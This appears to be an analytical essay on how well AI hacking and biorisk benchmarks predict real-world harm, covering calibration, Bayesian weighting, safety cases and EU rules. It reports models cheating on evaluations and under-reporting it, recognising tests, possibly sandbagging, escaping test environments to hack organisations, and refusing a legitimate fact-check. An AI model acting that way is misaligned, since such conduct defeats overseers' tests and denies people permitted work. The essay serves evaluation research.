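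Developers can also create uneven skills on purpose. ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training without reducing its other abilities. When this works, a general score will overstate the danger from hacking.

### Better tools and more practised users

A new way of using models can quickly make an old result obsolete. In RAND's retest, agents solved hacking challenges that had defeated people using chatbots. AISI's cap on tokens per puzzle also understates newer models' abilities by more than older models', because recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. But removing the cap makes success rates so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle.

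People also get better at using models, and the success rates from the university hacking competition that Tang and colleagues studied (62% for people used to working with AI on security, 27% for people with little such experience) give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the experienced share of users rose from 20% to 80%, the average success rate would rise as follows:

- before: 0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 27% = 34%
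- after: 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 27% = 55%

The model and its test score would be the same throughout. Part of the gap probably comes from hacking skill rather than skill with AI, so this is an upper estimate of what practice alone could do.

### Cheating and recognising a test

When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used trial submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR's three estimates of the length of task the model could complete half the time were:

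- 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours, if METR discards the attempts with cheating
- more than 270 hours, if cheating counts as success

The middle estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement, and judged the model's ability mainly from other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

AISI has found attempts to cheat in every model that it checked for them. The Decoder reports attempt rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with ability, and the rates seem to depend heavily on how each developer trains its models. An evaluator therefore can't estimate once how much cheating inflates scores and subtract that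 amount from every later score. Asking the models doesn't help much either, because they often failed to mention what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is. It is well documented that models can recognise tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. There is much less evidence of deliberate underperformance. Anthropic saw elevated awareness of being tested in Opus 5 but found no case of deliberate underperformance in its monitoring. For now, cheating looks like the larger source of error in ability tests, though a model that underperformed skilfully would be hard to catch.

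### Targets that change

Anthropic's Firefox test uses flaws in version 147 of the browser, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. The test also leaves out the browser's outer layer of protection. A model that scores 88% on it has shown skill at writing exploits, but none of those exploits would work against an updated browser. Defenders have been fixing flaws quickly. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from higher spending on searches rather than better models. Either way, many flaws that an older model could have used are now fixed on updated systems.

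Hardening a network can also have a large effect. AISI's Doing Life range is similar to The Last Ones, but it has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and checks that nobody has tampered with network traffic. As of July 2026, no model had finished it. A relation fitted to undefended networks would have badly overestimated the completion rate. It would have predicted partial progress better, since Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23.

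### Models from other developers

Most calibration data come from a few American companies, so the relation also needs checking on other developers' models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test case. Import AI (2026) describes its scores on the usual benchmarks as exceptionally strong and close to those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested its hacking ability. The results below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome.

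| Model | ExploitBench | Average steps on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |

General benchmarks would have overstated the danger of Kimi K3's hacking, and ExploitBench was a much better guide. A line through the top and bottom rows predicts about 14 steps for Kimi K3, fairly close to the actual 17. Three points, one of them an average over several models, can't establish a relation, but they suggest that a proxy close to the threat task predicts better across developers than a general one. Even ExploitBench would have misled a developer who looked only at its hardest level, because Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks but took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts.

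The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could explain the gap. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but get few examples of serious hacking. This explanation is plausible, but the same gap would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. A stronger test would check whether Kimi K3 also falls short in the parts of biology that Anthropic blocks but keeps up in the rest.

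If the explanation is right, a relation fitted to the original models will overstate the danger of distilled ones in the fields that safety tests cover. That is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker with enough data and skill could train an open-weight model further to add what the distillation left out. AISI also didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models it tested earlier, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

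### Does general ability keep the relation stable?

A checked proxy may keep predicting for newer models because models' abilities tend to improve together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. For benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. If one general ability drives both the proxy and the outcome, the relation between them should hold through many changes in the tests and the models.

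Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this idea on a large table of benchmark results. One common factor accounted for about half the variation, and most of the rest looked like noise, which somewhat supports the optimists' view. The exception was a second, borderline factor that separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

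The essay offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, performance on all tasks depends on one underlying ability, which developers can only raise or lower. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case, but the deep world is the only one where a calibration would stay valid if developers changed what they train.

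Opus 5's weak exploit development and Kimi K3's results both fit the contingent world better. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they include models from many years, and Epoch AI notes that models far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. This is the restricted-range problem again. A general score seems good enough for predicting that next year's models will be more dangerous than this year's, but it is a poor basis for concluding that two models with equal scores are equally dangerous. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can have a low general score and still be very capable in its own field.

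### Keeping a calibration current

Evaluators can keep test questions private to defend against leaks, but this doesn't stop models from getting better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) challenges the common assumption that private test sets protect against saturation. Cleaning up an old test may not help much either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found that revised common-sense tests ranked models much as the originals had, and were not substantially better at predicting performance on other tasks.

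Date-stamped snapshots, such as FrontierCyber's, at least record which software and flaws a score refers to. But a snapshot becomes outdated as defenders update their systems, and a fixed set of tasks gets too easy. AISI compromises by keeping 70 of its 96 puzzles as a constant set for historical comparison and adding harder tests alongside.

An expiry date would force developers to stop citing an old calibration, but there is no natural cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated questions, and used scores from one period to predict scores in later ones. The prediction errors grew steadily as the gap between periods lengthened, with no jump at any particular age. The study kept the models fixed while the questions got newer, so changes in the models would add to these errors.

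The pace of progress is also hard to build into a date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7. Over a six-month validity period, the two estimates imply growth of:

- 2^(6/8) = 1.7 times
- 2^(6/4.7) = 2.4 times

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. An expiry date chosen in November would have been too generous within months.

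It makes more sense to treat the date as a maximum and to recheck earlier when something relevant changes:

- the developer adopts a new training method, or tries to remove a particular skill
- the model comes from a developer outside the original data, or from distillation
- new agent software or a much larger computing budget becomes common
- two proxies that used to agree start to give different answers

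Anthropic's current practice is closer to a rule based on overall ability. It ran no human uplift trials on Opus 5 because the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. That saves a lot of money when skills rise together, but Opus 5 had an unusual mix of skills, so a relation between proxy and harm found in older models was less likely to hold for it. The known differences mostly made Opus 5 less dangerous. A rule based on training methods would be hard for outsiders to apply because they rarely learn what changed. They also can't rely on a new name as a warning, since a later version of Mythos Preview did much better on AISI's ranges under the same name.

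The most direct check is for evaluators to run a few attempts at the realistic task with each new model and compare the result with what the old relation predicts. In hacking, very few attempts can be enough. Suppose the relation predicts a 30% completion rate and the model finishes 8 of 10 attempts. If the prediction were right, a result that high would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the evaluators should stop using the relation.

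The same method fails where success is rare. Suppose a relation predicts that 5% of novices will succeed in the laboratory, but the true rate has risen to 15%. With ten novices, the chance of exactly one success is 32% at the old rate and 35% at the new one, so seeing one success would barely help distinguish the two rates. Biology still needs large trials, such as those Righetti proposes running every six months, while cheap checks on agents can run in between.

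An anchor can also saturate. The strongest models now finish The Last Ones in most attempts, which leaves little room for a result above the prediction. Evaluators will have to replace it with a harder anchor, and they should run both on the same few models before retiring the old one. Otherwise they won't know whether a surprising result on the new anchor comes from the model or the change of test.

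## How much weight an unchecked proxy can carry in a safety decision

Developers often have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has checked their tests against realistic evidence of harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a score from an unchecked test should change their estimate of the risk.

### What a low score does to the risk

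The rule uses the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = (chance of this score if the model is dangerous) / (chance of this score if it is harmless)

Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model then gets a low score, as 90% of harmless models would. The new risk depends on the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that would also score low:

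- miss rate 5%: odds = 0.25 × 0.05/0.90 = 0.014, a risk of 1.4%
- miss rate 60%: odds = 0.25 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.17, a risk of 14%

The developer doesn't know the miss rate of a test that nobody has validated. If the developer treats every rate from 5% to 60% as equally likely, the average is 32.5% and the risk after a low score is about 8%. The low score still more than halves the risk, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score on a test known to miss only 5%.

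Knowing how often a test misses dangerous models can change the decision. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Working safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/50, or 2%. A developer whose test is known to miss 5% of dangerous models could leave the safeguards off, but a developer with the unchecked test could not.

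### Why high and low scores differ in force

A model can score low because it lacks the ability, because the evaluators' elicitation was poor, or because it held back. Scoring high without the ability is harder, although leaked questions and cheating make it possible. A high score is therefore usually good evidence that the model can do the proxy task, while a low score is weaker evidence that it can't.

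The two results also depend on different unknowns. In the example, 10% of harmless models score high. If the test misses 5% of dangerous models, the likelihood ratio for a high score is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and the risk rises to 70%. If it misses 60%, the ratio is 0.40/0.10 = 4, and the risk rises to 50%. The developer should be worried in either case.

The weight of a high score depends more on how many harmless models also get one. If a test is so easy that 80% of harmless models and 95% of dangerous ones score high, a high score is only 1.2 times as likely from a dangerous model, and it raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 23%. Virology exams may now be roughly this uninformative for leading models, since nearly all of these models beat the experts.

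A low score needs two kinds of support before it can rule much out. One is full elicitation. Suppose the miss rate is 5% with good elicitation and 60% with poor elicitation, and there is a 30% chance that the elicitation was poor. The overall miss rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%,

and the risk after a low score is 5.6%, four times what it would be if the developer were sure of the elicitation.

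For a low proxy score to rule out a threat, the proxy must also test a task that the threat requires. Claude Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, yet an early version of it did about as well on AISI's simulated corporate network, probably because there were easier ways in. The low exploit score was accurate, but it did not rule out a successful attack on that network.

### Giving unchecked tests no weight

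Some researchers doubt that these tests should be used in safety decisions at all. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure would be. It also objects to treating a score as if it were the outcome, because halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

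*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the existing studies of AI biorisk as immature and often speculative, and concludes that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that developers disclose so little about most of their biology tests that outsiders can't tell what the tests measure.

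*How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that Peppin and colleagues had cited an OpenAI exercise, and that by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its own assessment. A reassuring review can therefore go out of date quickly. But the sceptics may still have been right about the tests, since the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices.

Giving a test no weight means setting its likelihood ratio at exactly 1, which assumes that dangerous models are as likely to score low as harmless ones. That assumption also needs evidence. For hacking it looks false, because models rank in roughly the same order on puzzles as on simulated networks.

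Ignoring the tests also doesn't settle what a developer should do. It leaves the risk estimate in the example at 20%, far above the 2% at which safeguards become worthwhile. A sceptic who wants fewer restrictions has to argue, with support from something other than the tests, that the risk was low to begin with.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that people who dismiss the tests altogether are demanding better evidence than budgets and release schedules allow. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the matter. Its *2025 in Review* says that all the leading developers have cited its tests, but also acknowledges their main weakness, which is that the link between scores and real-world risk remains an open question.

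### Using tests only as alarms

A more moderate position is that a cheap test should decide only which models get an expensive one. A false alarm then leads to an extra study rather than a blocked release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, includes a version of this approach. Developers run light, often automated tests at set points in a model's life, and assess the model in more depth if the results warrant it.

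The difficulty is that people tend to treat a silent alarm as an all-clear. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous and that 10% of harmless models set off the alarm:

- With a miss rate of 5%, the alarm sounds for 27 models, 19 of them dangerous, and misses 1.
- With a miss rate of 60%, it sounds for 16 models, 8 of them dangerous, and misses 12.

A cheap test that misses more dangerous models looks more convenient because it leads to fewer expensive studies. If evaluators follow up only on the models it flags, they will never learn how many dangerous ones it misses. They could estimate that number by also giving the expensive test to a few randomly chosen models that passed the cheap one.

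Biology tests have the opposite problem, because they now flag nearly every leading model. A better test may be possible. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) statistically estimates how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. Many tasks no longer separate them, but a harder group still does, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real risks. Nobody has yet confirmed that these tasks do matter, so a test built on them would also be unchecked.

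Expensive tests are also slow. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, excluding preparation, whereas the EU code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. A developer who relies on alarms still needs a policy for what to do after an alarm, while waiting for the expensive test's results.

### Acting as a precaution

Several developers have acted on worrying test scores without waiting for proof that the scores predict harm. Anthropic, for example, called its extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 precautionary, because improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could give serious help with weapons.

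Anthropic had been relying on low scores as evidence of safety, and it no longer had that evidence. This reasoning holds even if high scores do not predict harm.

The main argument for precaution is that a company can relax a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, whereas a pandemic is irreversible. SecureBio argues that biosecurity therefore has to act on less certain evidence than drug approval does, where a wrong decision does more limited damage. The EU code also adopts the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data.

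Precaution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Filters also hinder legitimate research. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers on what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real risk. When Turner tried to have AI agents check the draft's facts, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

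Another objection is that a precaution based on uncertainty has no obvious end. The developer should say in advance what result would justify lifting it, because otherwise it can change the standard later. Webull reports that Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly assist people seeking chemical or biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, from models that could "significantly help" such people to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but not the new one. The new wording is more specific and may well be better, but it is hard for outsiders to trust a change made after models had approached the old threshold.

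### Counting tests alongside other evidence

The remaining position is to treat every test as part of a larger body of evidence. Righetti, writing for METR, says trials are perhaps "first among equals" and wants policymakers to consider all the available evidence.

One reason not to rely on trials alone is that they may understate the risk, since volunteers may not get the most out of a model. SecureBio adds that readers may take a trial's result to mean "no risk" when the right conclusion is "this design can't see the risk".

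The laboratory trial with novices shows that a reassuring result can be weak evidence. The trial would have had a 64% chance of finding no significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and about a 95% chance if AI had made no difference. The likelihood ratio for "no significant effect" is therefore 0.64/0.95 = 0.67, the same as for a low score on a cheap test that misses 60% of dangerous models. The full result was stronger evidence, because the AI group did slightly worse. Even so, a trial doesn't deserve more weight than a benchmark just because it cost more.

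SecureBio ranks evidence in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of the model, trials with people, and actual incidents. It also suggests ways to connect the tiers. For example, if an older model failed to warn novices about a common mistake in a trial, researchers could write a benchmark question about that mistake and see whether newer models get it right. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection.

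Combining evidence can go wrong when several tests share a flaw. In the example, one low score on an unchecked test reduces the risk from 20% to 8%. A low score on a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce it to about 3%. But if the second test always gives the same result as the first, the risk stays at 8%. Written biology exams all leave out laboratory work, so low scores on five of them would be much weaker evidence than low scores on five independent tests.

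A broad judgement also gives a developer a lot of freedom. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability were mostly saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic decided whether the model could automate research jobs mainly by surveying 16 of its own staff. Such a survey is an unchecked proxy, and a doubtful one, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

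In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in its August 2026 report and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. That is easy to do when nobody has said how much each piece of evidence counts.

### A template from 2024

A *safety case* is one way to make the weighing of evidence explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

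In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for hacking, built on the inability argument. It works from the conclusion down to the test results:

1. The overall claim is that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk.
2. The developer breaks this down into *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model helps a "technical non-expert" to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
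3. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks and a passing score. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
4. The developer tests the model and argues that the elicitation was good enough.

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible, but it depends on judging correctly what is easy for a model. Recent models have uneven skills, which suggests that what they will find easy is not always obvious.

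Under the template, the developer must make a separate claim that if an AI system fails the proxy tasks, the risk model is of no concern. The developer can support this claim with expert judgement, experiments with people, or evidence that the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack. Goemans and colleagues also list reasons the claim might fail, which they call *defeaters*. For example, an evaluator under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the system does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review of the tasks as a partial remedy, and cautious thresholds in case others find better ways to elicit the system's capabilities.

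Expert opinion alone can still support the claim, so a developer could complete the template without checking any proxy against a realistic result. Goemans and colleagues accept that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes such a case less credible. They also note that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest giving the claims probabilities. This would be a real improvement. If a case needs five independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is

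0.9⁵ = 59%.

The model might still be safe if one of the claims were false, but the argument would no longer show it.

Leading models now solve most expert hacking puzzles, so their developers can't use this version of the argument. It could still work for weaker models if someone keeps it up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. Goemans and colleagues similarly ask for a plan to revise the case when attackers' methods change.

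### What company policy and the EU code require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, does not tie its thresholds to particular test scores. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer that outside bodies judge the arguments.

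This flexibility avoids a fixed passing score that might soon become meaningless. But it also lets a developer see the result of an unchecked test before deciding how much the test counts, unless an outside reviewer objects.

The EU code is more definite about validity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, requires evaluations of the riskiest models to have three qualities:

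- *Internal validity* means that the results are accurate within the test. Developers can show it with large enough samples, for example, or by keeping test questions out of training data.
- *External validity* means that the test is "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for behaviour outside it.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same methods.

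The definition of external validity seems to require the kind of checking that this subject mostly lacks. The suggested ways of showing it are much weaker, and include describing the test environment, describing how it differs from the real world, and using a variety of environments. A developer could carefully list everything that a hacking puzzle leaves out without measuring how much any of it matters.

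The code is stricter about elicitation. Evaluators must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and test the model with the tools people are likely to use with it. Developers must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. They therefore have a reason to record predictions and outcomes, since without that record they can't show that a small margin is enough.

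One part of the code relies heavily on light benchmarks. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if the new model scores no higher on these benchmarks, presents no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would increase the risk. One effect is that such a model is exempt from independent outside evaluation. Anthropic has used similar reasoning outside the code. In May 2026, for example, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model.

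The exemption saves effort when the benchmarks still separate models, but it is nearly useless when they are saturated. Even on expert puzzles that were not saturated, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were level, yet Mythos Preview solved twice as many defended exploit tasks. The code specifies state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, so a lot depends on how strictly the Commission interprets those terms.

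The Commission can now insist on a strict reading. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

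*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. These first cases may not settle what external validity requires, because the incidents raise questions about containment and the AI Act's research exemption rather than about whether test scores predict harm.

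### Grading the evidence

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or *indirect*, meaning they involve different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. Panels would lower the rating for a trial that relied on a surrogate endpoint because it measured a different outcome.

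A simplified version for AI could start every piece of evidence at "high" and take off one level for each serious gap between the evidence and the claim.

| Evidence | Claim | Serious gaps | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Mid-2025 models did not make the volunteers five times as successful | None | High |
| RAND's retest with agents | A novice could carry out these attacks on an undefended system | No novices took part | Moderate |
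| Laboratory trial with novices | 2026 models would not double novices' success | Older models, imprecise result | Low |
| GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy | The model could break into a well-run company | No human defenders, accidental head start | Low |
| Low virology score, full elicitation | The model would not help a novice make a virus | No laboratory work, no novice | Low |
| Low virology score, weak elicitation | The model would not help a novice make a virus | As above, plus weak elicitation | Very low |

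The same trial appears twice with different grades because a grade applies to a claim, not to a study. The lower grade is not a criticism of the researchers, who never said their result would hold for later models.

Grades can also limit how much a low score reduces the estimated risk. The table below shows this for the earlier example of a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. For each grade, it uses the highest miss rate a cautious developer might consider plausible. These rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from comparing past scores with realistic results.

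| Grade of the low score | Highest plausible miss rate | Risk after the low score |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 20% | 5% |
| Low | 60% | 14% |
| Very low | 90% | 20% |

If safeguards are worthwhile above a 2% risk, a low score would justify leaving them off only if it were high-grade evidence. Much lower-grade evidence is enough for a high score to justify adding them, since the developer can remove them later if better evidence shows that they are unnecessary. GRADE allows for this difference by rating the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. For example, a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence when a patient's life is in danger.

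Experts will disagree about some grades, as they do in medicine. One might lower a grade two levels because a trial used older models, and another might not lower a grade at all for a small head start on a simulated network. But each disagreement would be about a specific gap, and a study could often resolve it. For example, RAND could raise its retest's grade from moderate to high by having novices run the agents.
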